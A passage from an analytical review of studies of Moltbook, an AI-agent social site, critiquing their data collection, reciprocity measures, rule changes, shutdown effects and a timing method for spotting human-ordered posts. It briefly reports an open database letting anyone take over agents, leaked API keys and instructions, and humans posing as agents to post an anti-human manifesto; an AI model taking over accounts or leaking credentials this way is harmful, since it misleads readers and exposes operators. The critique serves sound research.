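| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
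|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | January 27 to 31 | 44,411 | Counts only |
| Zhang and colleagues | January 28 to February 5 | 137,485 | 345,580 |
| Price and colleagues | January 28 to February 8 | 20,040 | 192,410 |
| De Marzo and colleagues, February version | January 27 to February 8 | 369,209 | 3,026,275 |
| Li | January 27 to February 10 | 226,938 | 447,043 |
| Gautam and colleagues | January 27 to April 14 | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 |
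| De Marzo and colleagues, October version | Late January to October 6 | 4.19 million | 19.6 million |

Li calls the collection of posts exhaustive, yet De Marzo and colleagues had about 142,000 more posts from a period that ended two days earlier. The collection method may explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues' program started with recent posts and paged back to the launch. Such a program isn't limited to 50 posts every two minutes, but it can't retrieve anything the site has already removed. A program that runs continuously can save a post before it disappears, but may miss posts when many appear at once.

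The teams also disagree about how many comments existed. Li's 447,043 comments are 11.6 percent of an estimated 3.86 million. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that they stored 24 percent of all comments, which implies a total of about 12.6 million. A few very large discussions held most of the comments, so missing or excluding some of those discussions can change the total greatly.

Measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run in both directions, depends heavily on the definitions used. Li found 1.09 percent, while Zhang and colleagues found 4.1 percent. Li compares his figure with 20 to 30 percent in human social networks and concludes that agents broadcast instead of conversing.

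Both studies calculate reciprocity as the share of links that are returned. Li counted 68,207 links and 371 pairs of agents linked in both directions. Each pair contributes two links, so reciprocity is 2 × 371 / 68,207, or 1.09 percent. Zhang and colleagues counted 3,083 mutual pairs and 142,899 one-way pairs, which gives 6,166 / 149,065, or 4.1 percent. Dividing mutual pairs by all linked pairs, as some analysts do, would have given them 2.1 percent.

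But they defined a link differently. Li links agent A to agent B if A commented on a post that B wrote. Zhang and colleagues link A to the author of whatever A replied to, whether a post or a comment. Suppose B writes a post, A comments on it, and B answers A's comment. Zhang and colleagues count that as a mutual exchange, but Li does not, because B hasn't commented on a post that A wrote. Li's definition therefore misses direct replies to comments, the most ordinary way of answering someone on a forum.

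Gaps in the data lower measured reciprocity further. Suppose a share *r* of links are reciprocated and the record keeps each link with probability *p*. A recorded link counts as reciprocated only if the return link was recorded too, so measured reciprocity is *p* × *r*. If a quarter of links are recorded, a true reciprocity of 20 percent would be measured as 5 percent.

Real losses are less regular because Li tried to collect every comment up to February 5 but favoured heavily discussed posts afterwards, so dividing 1.09 by 0.116 wouldn't reliably correct for the missing comments. Also, 39 percent of the comments Li collected had no author name, so they can't form links. Low reciprocity in such a record is weak evidence that agents rarely answered one another.

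Gautam and colleagues report a third value, 5.85 percent, but it doesn't follow from the counts they publish. With 1,774 mutual pairs and 127,238 links, Li's formula gives 2.8 percent.

Two studies of the same archive draw opposite conclusions from the times of day when agents posted. Zhang and colleagues found peaks during American and European business hours and inferred that people were running most of the agents interactively. Over the full 78 days, Gautam and colleagues found that each hour of the day accounted for between 3.45 and 5.34 percent of posts. They called this nearly uniform and treated it as a sign of automation. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in posting patterns after the first days. The collector's limit may also have lowered the counts for the busiest hours in February, though probably not in the quieter spring. Even in the 78-day data, the busiest hour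 had 55 percent more posts than the quietest, which another analyst might call a clear daily rhythm.

The two versions of De Marzo and colleagues' paper allow a better comparison, since the same team used similar methods on 12 days of data and then on eight months. In February they found that upvotes rose, on average, in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.78, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit it would have had about ten times as many. In the October version this exponent was 0.79, although other exponents changed.

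The team also checked whether their recording method had produced the result. If upvotes stop arriving while comments continue, a post recorded late will have extra comments but no extra votes, so they followed 757,146 posts for at least 72 hours and compared them at equal ages. The exponent was lower in this group but hardly changed with age, falling from 0.672 at two hours to 0.666 at 72. The crawl took only one snapshot a day, so the team could learn little from this test about a post's first hours, but nearly all the votes and comments had arrived by the end of the first day.

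Other findings from the February version, about the shape of conversations, apply only to discussions with fewer than 100 comments, because the API returned at most 100 per discussion. This cutoff excluded 2.9 percent of posts but 83 percent of comments. Among the remaining discussions, 69.5 percent contained no replies to comments. The largest discussions may have looked quite different.

The October version also has gaps. From June onwards, the crawl captured about 85 percent of new posts.

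### Chirper.ai, where researchers had the prompts

Agents were already populating Chirper.ai, a site modelled on X, before Moltbook existed. Chirper.ai gave each agent a memory and repeatedly asked it to choose from a menu of actions such as posting, searching, liking or following. For *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) collected 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents, from April 2023 to May 2024. That is a mean of about 219 posts per agent, whereas the median agent in the Moltbook archive posted four times.

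Hashemi and Macy also had information that observers of Moltbook usually lack. They could read each agent's "backstory", the initial prompt that gave it its personality, and they knew who followed whom and since when. They could therefore measure how closely agents kept to their backstories. Posts resembled the backstories at first, but less so over time.

Agents that follow one another may write alike because they influence one another or because they were alike to begin with. The dates of the follows also helped Hashemi and Macy separate these explanations. They found evidence that agents were already alike when they connected, since agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent. But the similarity between connected agents then rose about sixfold in a year. The same happened among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so matching prompts can't be the whole explanation.

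The researchers are right to say only that this is consistent with social influence, because a site-wide change, such as a new language model behind the agents, could also make connected agents more alike. Comparing them with unconnected agents over the same months would help separate the two explanations.

Hashemi and Macy found that reciprocity on Chirper was comparable to that in human networks. The Moltbook studies found low reciprocity, but they measured comments while Hashemi and Macy measured follows, so the results don't contradict each other. An agent can follow another back with one action and never speak to it. The two sites also differ in their models, their software and the choices they offer agents, so even studies that used the same measure would not show which of these differences caused a gap in reciprocity.

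### The operators in the archive

The Moltbook collector also has a table for follows, but Gautam and colleagues left it out of the public release because they were concerned that the full list could reveal clusters of agents belonging to the same person. For follows, they publish only each agent's follower and following counts. The full list would be valuable to researchers for the same reason, since they need to know whether 141 agents represent 141 operators or one.

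The precaution is incomplete, since the published table of agents includes each owner's account name on X. Researchers already use such links between agents and owners. Li found that 31 percent of 18,651 owners' accounts had no followers, and took this as a sign of disposable accounts. Replacing each name with a random code would let researchers count owners without seeing their names, although someone might still recognise an owner from what the agents write.

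Gautam and colleagues argue that the project does not involve human subjects, because agents wrote all the content and anyone could already read it. They acknowledge that operators may not have expected or agreed to the archiving. The claim that agents wrote all the content depends on people not posting through agents' accounts, which nobody can verify for every post.

Agents can disclose information that their operators never meant to publish. Zhang and colleagues searched the archived text for API keys, which let anyone who has them use an account at its owner's expense. They found 572 strings that matched the usual patterns, posted by 101 agents, though some may not have been working keys. They also found 6,128 references to agents' private instructions. Gautam and colleagues keep posts in their original form so that security researchers can study real attacks, and their licence lets anyone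 copy the data. An operator who finds a leaked key has to cancel it even after deleting the post from Moltbook, because strangers may already have downloaded a copy.

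## How Moltbook's rules, filters and shutdown changed the record

Even a complete copy of Moltbook's posts would be hard to interpret, because the site kept changing what agents could do and what visitors could see. Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed much of this history from copies of the site's instruction files in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They compared successive copies, identified six changes between January 31 and early March 2026, and measured activity before and after each change. The table lists these changes alongside the launch, the shutdown and the sale to Meta.

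| Date in 2026 | Change | Measurements it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Launch, with visits every four hours and no apparent limit on opening accounts | Number of agents |
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | Activity of the busiest agents, gaps between comments |
| January 31 or February 1, to February 3 | Shutdown, then cancellation of every login | How long agents stay, any comparison across the break |
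| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes | Posting rates, speed of replies |
| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, one new board | Comparisons of early and late arrivals |
| February 14 | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency on the "general" board | Share of each topic, by board |
| By February 25 | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following | Number of posts, follower networks |
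| About March 1 | New checklist that puts replies first, encourages upvotes and discourages idle posting | Numbers of posts, replies and votes |
| March 10 | Sale to Meta | Trends that run across the date |

The entry for the launch relies on Gal Nagli of Wiz, who NDTV reported as saying that account creation appeared to have no rate limit. Fortune reported that Nagli was also able to edit any existing post. There is no evidence that anyone used this flaw to change early posts, but a study that traces a theme to its first post has to assume that nobody did.

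Zerhoudi and colleagues' data can't show whether Moltbook's new owner changed the rules after the sale, because their last archived file dates from March 5 and the posts they collected end on March 9.

An archived file also shows only the rules Moltbook gave agents, which may differ from what its servers enforced. Li reports that five days after the comment limit appeared, an agent called ClaudeOpenBot posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, typically 2.2 seconds apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no effect from the limit and suggest that a later influx of agents hid the effect. A simpler explanation is that Moltbook wasn't yet enforcing the limit.

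### The shutdown

Li says the outage lasted 44 hours in both the February 7 version and the February 12 revision. But the revision also dates it from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is almost 68 hours. The start date may be a day too early, since counting from 17:35 on February 1 gives 43 hours and 50 minutes, and Li's introduction dates the shutdown to February 1 in one place.

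Neither starting time fits the rest of the record. Li's own data include 101 comments dated February 2, from four accounts that later flooded the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on February 1 and 2, and Jiang and colleagues took a screenshot of the site on February 2. Moltbook may have been only partly offline, or offline for less time than either figure. Until someone establishes which, researchers can't tell whether the shutdown kept an agent from posting on those days or the agent chose not to post.

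Li compared posts from January 27 to 31 with posts from February 3 to 5. The share of promotional posts rose from 20.1 to 28.0 percent, while casual social content fell by 59.8 percent and technical content rose by 33.4 percent. Agents may have begun to behave differently, or different agents may have been posting.

Suppose the site had 1,000 posts before the shutdown, 201 of them promotional. Afterwards, every promoter returns and posts exactly as before, but the agents behind 35 percent of the other posts never come back. The site now has 201 promotional posts out of about 720, so the promotional share has risen from about 20 percent to 28 percent even though no agent has become more promotional.

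Something like this probably happened, since an agent could return only if its operator reconnected it. A researcher could check by looking only at agents that posted in both periods. If their promotional share stayed flat, the increase came from which agents returned and which joined. If it rose, some agents had changed, though perhaps only because their operators gave them new instructions.

The shutdown may also have contributed little to the increase. In Li's data, promotional content had already risen from 13 percent on January 27 and 28 to 21 percent on January 31, so a further rise was likely anyway. The starting figure of 20.1 percent is also uncertain because of Hackerclaw's thousands of near-identical posts. If they all fell within Li's first period, removing them would change the figure to between 11 and 22 percent, depending on how many Li's method had labelled promotional.

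The login reset also makes it harder to measure how long agents stay. Of the 629 agents Li classed as autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing in the second. Li suggests that many were experiments their operators abandoned, but the reset may have locked out some working agents whose operators never noticed.

### Rule changes that coincided with other events

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat each rule change as a natural experiment and conclude that hard constraints work but soft guidance doesn't. This is plausible, because a server can reject a comment but can't force a model to follow guidance. However, Moltbook's activity was so unstable in February that comparing one week with the next is a poor way to isolate a rule's effect.

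The limits on new agents seem to have had the largest effect. Before February 8, new agents took an average of 32.9 actions on their first day. Afterwards they took 4.0, a fall of 88 percent. Almost all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, while posts hardly changed, from 3.8 to 3.6. The rule allowed 20 comments, so it doesn't explain why the average newcomer wrote almost none.

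A change in which agents were posting explains it better. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 73,750 agents made their first post on February 9, the day after the rule appeared. Of that day's 371,221 posts, 96 percent were token transactions, mostly under MBC-20, a scheme that outside developers had introduced. An agent claims units of a cryptocurrency by posting a short line of code, and a program outside Moltbook reads the code and credits the agent with the units. An agent set up to claim tokens had no reason to comment. The week before the rule also had unusually many comments, including 4.4 million on February 5, the most Ayan counted on any day.

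Token posts also distort the apparent effect of more frequent visits. The share of posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent after February 5, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to posts increasing faster than comments. But in Ayan's two months of data, only 8.2 percent of token posts received a comment, compared with 61.3 percent of conversational posts. A surge in token posts would therefore have lowered the overall share even if agents had commented on conversational posts as often as before.

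After the cryptocurrency ban of February 14, daily cryptocurrency posts on "general" fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 to 4,167, but their share of the board fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. Those figures imply that other posts fell by 79 percent, from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500. Because the whole board had become much quieter, the ban can account for little more than the small difference between the two declines. Zerhoudi and colleagues group the ban with hard constraints, although the change they found was a sentence in the instruction file.

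Posts then fell by 48 percent after the March redesign, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to a new line against posting "just because it's been a while". They think Moltbook made the change around March 1, but they divided their data at March 5, when the archive first captured it. If the new line had cut posting immediately on March 1, the low counts from March 1 to 4 would have pulled down the average for the "before" period. Instead, that average was 33,868 posts a day, slightly higher than in the week after February 25. Either the redesign came later than March 1 or its effect was not immediate. The fall to 17,616 posts a day may also have been the end of a temporary surge, since posting was still 45 percent higher than before February 25.

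### Posts that only the agent's log shows

In February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a machines-only puzzle. Wilson and colleagues describe how it works in the instructions they gave their thirteen agents. When an agent submits a post or comment, the site's response may contain a simple arithmetic problem written in garbled text. The agent must find the two numbers and the operation, and return the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. Moltbook suspends agents that fail ten times.

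Moltbook hides an agent's post from the public until the agent solves an arithmetic problem written in distorted text, according to ClawHub's *Moltbook Publisher*, a page for an add-on that helps agents post. The page's example begins "A lO^bSt-Er SwImS aT tW/eNtY fOuR". The lobster swims at 24 centimetres per second and slows by seven, so the answer is 17.00. Trusted agents and administrators skip the puzzle, according to a copy of Moltbook's instructions in skills.cat's *moltbook bot*.

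If an agent fails the puzzle or runs out of time, its log still records that it wrote a post. Wilson and colleagues warn that their logs may therefore show more activity than the public record. This matters most when researchers compare language models, because in the public record a model that is bad at the puzzle will look like one that rarely tries to post.

Suppose two agents each set out to post 100 times, and one fails 5 percent of puzzles while the other fails 40 percent. The first ends up with about 95 visible posts. If failures add up over time, the second is suspended at its tenth failure, after about 25 attempts and 15 visible posts. An observer would see the first agent posting about six times as much as the second, even though both were equally willing to post.

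The puzzle can also cause overcounting. Zerhoudi and colleagues' API data include posts that had not passed it, and label each post with its status. In the week before February 25, 60.3 percent of posts were verified, 28.7 percent were pending and 10.9 percent had failed. In the following week, 27.6 percent were verified and 66.8 percent were pending. The archived instructions first described the puzzle on February 25, but it must have been running earlier, because posts from the week before already had these labels. It was also in the news by February 18.

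Zerhoudi and colleagues report that posts rose by 160 percent between those two weeks, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day. Based on their percentages, verified posts rose by only 19 percent, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Most of the added posts had not passed the puzzle and may never have appeared in any agent's feed. They conclude that the puzzle failed to reduce spam because the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled, but this conclusion depends on counting posts that the puzzle may have been hiding. The right test is whether spam increased among verified posts.

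They also report that failures fell from 10.9 to 5.6 percent of all posts, a total that includes the growing number still pending. But among posts that had either passed or failed, the failure rate rose from 15 to 17 percent.

Rate limits also hide activity. When Wilson and colleagues' agents reached a limit, their sessions kept running but produced nothing visible, and the researchers sometimes had to restart them by hand. A limit also makes very active agents look alike. ClawHub lists a maximum of 50 comments a day, half the January figure, so an agent that would have written 60 comments and one that would have written 600 would both post 50. It is unclear when the limit changed, so it is hard to say whether any fall in the busiest agents' comments after January was due to the agents' behavior or the lower limit.

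### The four accounts that flooded the comments

Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected in the first part of the study, or 32.4 percent. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, a median of 12 seconds apart. Li takes this as evidence that one person controlled all four. That may be right, but independent scripts watching the same list of new posts would also tend to comment close together. Li's text analysis also points away from a single operator, because the four accounts' comments varied more than those of ordinary agents.

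Their share then fell to 0.5 percent. Li writes in the abstract that this happened "after platform intervention", but doesn't identify in the body of the paper an intervention that stopped them. Of the accounts' 118,455 comments with a usable date, 118,199 (99.8 percent) came on February 5. The flood may have ended without intervention, because the operator had finished, run out of money or lost interest.

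The archived rules contain no obvious explanation either. The February 5 change concerned how often agents visit, and the February 8 limits applied only to new agents, whereas these accounts had been commenting since January 31. Moltbook may have suspended them, or begun enforcing its existing limit of 100 comments a day in response to the flood. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether the accounts kept trying to comment after February 5. Rejected requests would suggest that Moltbook had stopped them, while no requests would suggest that the operator had.

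The comparison is weaker still because, at the same point, Li stopped trying to collect every comment and added only about 41,000 from the later period, mostly from heavily discussed posts. The four accounts had mostly targeted new posts with few votes, so if they had continued on a smaller scale, the later sample could have missed much of their activity.

The 32 percent is also a share of only the comments Li collected. The four accounts' known comments make up just 3.4 percent of the total Li estimated for the site over the two weeks. Their true share could be higher, because Li's collection may have missed some of their comments too. The flood certainly distorted Li's sample, but it may have been a fairly small part of what agents on Moltbook were reading.

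### How much the instruction file explains

Moltbook's skill.md suggested three subjects for posts: something the agent had helped its human with, a tricky problem it wanted advice on, and life as an agent. Li searched for phrases associated with each and found them in 5,585 of 226,938 posts, or 2.46 percent. Posts about agent life made up 1.37 percent of all posts and requests for advice 0.76 percent. The rest of the matching posts were stories of helping a human.

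This measure is rough and could be too high or too low. An agent might write "stuck on" or "being an AI" without having seen the suggestions, while another might follow them closely in words that Li didn't search for. The phrase "my human", which Li traces to the same file, was far more common than these matches. An agent that reads "your human" in its instructions will naturally write "my human" in a post. Li's explanation for the phrase's decline is that the shutdown disrupted the suggestions. Archived copies of the file could help test this, since the explanation would be much less likely if the line was still there after February 3.

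Posts that matched the suggestions received an average of 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for the rest. This doesn't establish that following the file made posts more popular, because Li also classed 52.5 percent of the rest as promotional, compared with 16.6 percent of the matching posts. The averages are also unreliable because a few early posts had scores in the hundreds of thousands.

The file may therefore have had only a modest influence on what agents wrote about, but the instructions also affected how often agents visited and what they did there. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow the checklist in heartbeat.md step by step and largely ignore advice in skill.md. For example, skill.md had long recommended upvoting, but 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes.

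The March redesign tested this idea by moving two pieces of advice into the checklist. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. The checklist also made replying to activity on an agent's own posts its first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few for an effect to appear. That is hard to reconcile with their account of how agents work, since an agent that fetches the checklist every 30 minutes would have read the new version about 190 times in four days. Many active accounts may have been scripts that never read the checklist, or operators may have replaced it with their own, as Wilson and colleagues did for their thirteen agents.

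### What a log of changes would make possible

Moltbook could resolve many of these uncertainties by publishing a log of its changes. Each entry would need to give the exact time, the old and new wording, whether the servers enforced the rule, and which accounts it covered. Daily totals of rejected requests, pending posts and removed posts would let researchers estimate how much agents had tried to do, and so tell whether a quiet day reflected fewer attempts or more refusals.

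With exact times, a researcher could also study the limits on new agents by comparing those that joined in the few hours before the rule took effect with those that joined in the few hours after. These groups would probably be much more alike than arrivals from two different weeks, and the comparison could stop before the rush of February 9. If Moltbook first introduced a rule for a random half of agents, the other half would show what happens without it, though imperfectly, because agents in the two halves would still read and answer one another.

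A log that listed current limits and detection methods in full would help spammers avoid them. Moltbook could publish the wording of its rules immediately and hold back the details of enforcement for a few months. The delay would do researchers little harm, since most of them work from archived data.

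## Telling scheduled posts from posts a human ordered

Within days of Moltbook's launch, 404 Media reported that the site had left its database open, so that anyone could take control of any agent and post whatever they liked. Desmarais reports in the Euronews article *AI or human?* that the database held a key for each agent that allowed a full takeover. The database also showed who owned the agents. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each.

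That ratio counts registrations, so it can exaggerate how many active agents a typical owner has. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that only 20,894 agents had posted by February 2. The leaked keys are a bigger problem for studying the posts. A person who had an agent's key could post under its name, and the public record would look the same as if the agent had written the post.

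Desmarais reports that Peter Girnus claimed on X to have posed as "Agent #847,291" and published a viral AI manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Complex also reports his claim that the manifesto took 20 minutes, but connects it with a different viral post, about agents planning a platform that humans couldn't read. The Express Tribune quoted a manifesto that fits Desmarais's description, but the agent that posted it was called "Evil", not "Agent #847,291".

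There is also reason to doubt Girnus's confession. Lead Stories' *Satirical Post About Owning 'Eleven Properties In The Metaverse'* (2026), a fact-check of another of his stories, notes that he often posts tall tales about corporate failures presented as triumphs. He may well have written a manifesto, but his account of doing so is no better verified than the manifesto.

Matt Schlicht, who opened the site, replied to the general suspicion on February 12. According to Desmarais, he said humans can influence the agents but the agents make their own decisions. Both claims can be true of the site as a whole, but they don't show whether a human ordered a particular post.

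### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate the two kinds of post across the whole site using their timestamps. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at even intervals, whereas a person may order a post at any time. Li therefore took the gaps between each agent's consecutive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes fast and slow posters comparable. For example, gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours have a CoV of 0.20, and so do gaps of 3, 4 and 5 days.

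Li left out comments because an agent may answer a mention without waiting for its timer. Li also dropped gaps of less than a second, treating them as duplicate submissions, and required at least five posts per author. Only 9,838 of 55,932 authors had that many.

| CoV | Li's category | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
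| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li calls agents below 0.5 autonomous (15.3 percent) and agents above 1.0 human-influenced (54.8 percent). The press mostly knows the figures from the version of the paper dated five days earlier, which were 26.5 percent autonomous and 36.8 percent human-influenced. Desmarais reported those figures, rounded. Between versions, Li stopped counting comments, added four days of data and raised the minimum from three posts to five.

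The minimum matters because a short record can look regular by luck. If an author posts at random times, the two gaps between three posts have a 35 to 50 percent chance of a CoV below 0.5, depending on which standard formula for the standard deviation the analyst uses. With five posts, the chance is still 13 to 20 percent. Longer records are much less likely to pass by luck, so luck doesn't account for all 1,510 of Li's autonomous agents, but it probably accounts for some of them.

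### What an obedient agent would score

Li's reasoning assumes that an agent on a timer posts on a timer. But a heartbeat only gives the agent an opportunity to post, and it often declines. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did on the last visit. The number of visits from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

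CoV = √(1−*p*)

The four-hour interval cancels out, so the result is the same for any fixed timer. An agent that posts on half its visits has a CoV of 0.71, which Li counts as mixed. An agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. An agent that rarely posts has a true CoV just under 1, so chance will put some of these agents above the cutoff for the human-influenced group.

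The February shutdown distorts the CoV more. An agent that posts on every visit might have 20 gaps of four hours and one gap of 44 hours while the site was down. Its mean gap is 124/21 = 5.9 hours, the standard deviation is 8.5 hours, and the CoV is 1.44. Li's thresholds would classify this agent as human-influenced, even though a human only logged it back in. If the outage lasted 68 hours, as the dates in Li's paper imply, the CoV is 1.93.

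A longer record would not fix this. With *n* gaps of four hours and one of 44, the CoV is 10√*n*/(*n* + 11), which stays above 1 for every *n* from 2 to 76. Li's fourteen days, minus the shutdown, fit only 73 four-hour gaps. So Li would classify every agent that kept a perfect four-hour schedule on both sides of the shutdown as human-influenced, provided it had enough posts to be classified.

Li could have avoided this by removing the gap that spans the shutdown. The paper describes only a filter for gaps under a second, and it mentions no adjustment for the shutdown when it explains the CoV. Li has released the analysis code, so anyone with the data could rerun the classification without that gap and see how many agents change category.

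Moltbook's change from four-hour to half-hour visits on February 5 has a similar effect, even without an outage. The table compares several cases.

| What happens | CoV | Label under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts on every four-hour visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent posts on half its visits, at random | 0.71 | Mixed |
| An agent posts on one visit in ten, at random | 0.95 | Mixed |
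| An agent posts on every visit: 20 four-hour gaps, then 48 half-hour gaps | 1.04 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts on every visit: 20 four-hour gaps and the 44-hour outage | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| A person dictates one post every day, at a random time between 7 and 10 in the morning | 0.05 | Autonomous |

It is harder to say how much the outage distorted Li's totals. When Li classified agents within short windows, the autonomous share was 47.9 percent for February 3 to 6 and 39.3 percent for February 7 to 10, compared with 15.3 percent for the whole period. Neither short window spans the outage, so we would expect these higher shares if the outage made regular agents look irregular over the whole period. But short windows also contain fewer posts per agent, so more agents look regular by chance.

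The outage does not seem to be the main reason for the high human-influenced share. Luo and colleagues applied Li's threshold of 1.0 to posts they had collected by February 2, before the restart, and it marked 2,142 agents as human-influenced, about half of the 4,197 in their sample with at least three posts. Li's lowest autonomous share, 9.2 percent, also comes from January 30 to February 2. Posting in the first week really was uneven, and skipped visits alone can't explain that because they keep the CoV below 1. Owners trying out a new agent probably ordered a burst of posts and then left it alone, which would support part of Li's interpretation. But software faults and interrupted connections would produce similar bursts.

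Li's autonomous agents, the ones with regular timing, posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours has only six opportunities a day. Some may have been on a half-hour schedule. Others may have been scripts that upload text at fixed intervals without using a model. One cluster of 156 posts in Li's data, about minting a token called CLAW, came mostly from agents with regular timing. A program that claims tokens every two hours would score close to zero and count as autonomous.

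### Who came back first

Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-ordered or agent-initiated on which to check the method. The main evidence for it comes from the shutdown, when the site cancelled every login. Li reasoned that agents with attentive human operators would return sooner. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

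The baseline of 36.9 percent matches the earlier version, where 2,877 of 7,807 authors had a CoV above 1.0, and not the later version, whose classification gives an overall share of 54.8 percent. The test statistic is also the same in both versions to two decimal places. Li seems to have carried the whole test over from the earlier paper, so it is not evidence about the newer labels.

The test is also partly circular. An agent that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has a gap in its record at least as long as the outage. That gap alone can push an otherwise regular agent's score above 1.0. Agents that never returned and agents that joined later have no such gap. Early returners would therefore tend to score as irregular even if they all ran on timers.

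Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In the shutdown test, human-operated agents came back first because people had to log them in again. To explain the autonomous share of 47.9 percent on February 3 to 6, however, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did. The test's percentage and the 47.9 percent could both be correct, since the first covers six hours and the second four days. But Li's explanation for the 47.9 percent can't be right as stated, because an agent with a cancelled login needed a person to reconnect it, even if it ran on a timer.

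A better test would classify agents using only their posts from before the shutdown and then compare how soon each group returned. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because an operator who pays enough attention to reconnect an agent within an hour may then leave it to post on its own for a week.

Li also looked for support in other signals. In the earlier version, agents with irregular timing were more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers (28.5 percent of the most irregular agents, against 18.3 percent of the most regular) and scored higher on a measure of promotional and task-like language. Li presented these associations as validation. Both disappeared in the later version, and Li presented their absence as a sign that the signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can schedule advertisements. Still, the loss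 of the associations must count somewhat against the method if their presence was evidence for it.

Conclusions that depend on the labels have also changed. In the earlier paper, threads started by autonomous agents drew more comments on average than threads started by human-influenced agents (24.8 against 21.8). In the later paper, they drew fewer (14.7 against 24.3).

Li also concludes that human influence fades within a couple of replies, with a "half-life" of 0.58 levels of conversation. Most of the reported evidence is about length. Threads from human-influenced authors went from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in direct replies and 16 at the next level. A half-life of 0.58 implies a much steeper initial drop. Replies are also shorter than opening posts on most forums, and a short reply can still completely follow the lead of the post it answers.

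### Tracing six viral themes

The most widely repeated finding is about the posts that made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li searched for keywords and found the earliest matching post. Li then checked the timing category of that post's author and compared the theme's share of content before and after the shutdown. A theme counted as likely human-seeded if either its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or its share fell by more than half. If the wording matched Moltbook's instruction file, Li attributed the theme to the platform instead.

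| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a mock religion about lobsters | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Platform-suggested |
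| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence because there were only four authors to classify, and they look much like anybody else on the site. If someone picked four authors at random from Li's population, where 15.3 percent are autonomous, there would be a 51 percent chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous and a 39 percent chance that at least three were human-influenced.

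The falls in share are also inconclusive, because a theme's share can shrink when other content grows. Cryptocurrency's share supposedly fell because human operators were slow to return, yet Li also found that promotional content rose after the restart because people with something to sell returned fastest. This apparent conflict may arise because the keywords, which include "crypto", "memecoin" and the names of three tokens, missed many of the newer token posts.

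The choice of keywords also determines which post counts as the first on a topic. The keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match, on January 28, was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and more like careful human writing. But the agents on Moltbook ran on trained language models, which write fluent essays on such subjects.

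The probable author is an agent named Dominus. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of how agents describe themselves, cites a post by Dominus called "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains", a title that closely fits Li's description. On the night of January 28, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If Dominus is the author, then software controlled the account that Li's method treats as a sign of human prompting, at least when it was commenting.

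Many agents may also have taken up the topic of consciousness independently. Lewis points out that OpenClaw's default SOUL.md tells the agent "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Lewis consulted a copy of the file in April, so the January version may have differed. Li found that 88.3 percent of consciousness content was in opening posts and took this as a sign that people were broadcasting it. Thousands of agents with similar default files would produce the same pattern.

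Tracing a single post to its source can sometimes reveal more than its timing does. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, examined the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Fortune (2026) reported that two led back to people promoting AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that had never existed. Li's timing evidence was weakest on secret languages, and tracing the screenshots gave a much clearer answer, though only for those three. Fortune also mentions that models' training data probably included news coverage of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots were said to have invented a language, so some agents could have raised the idea without a human prompting them.

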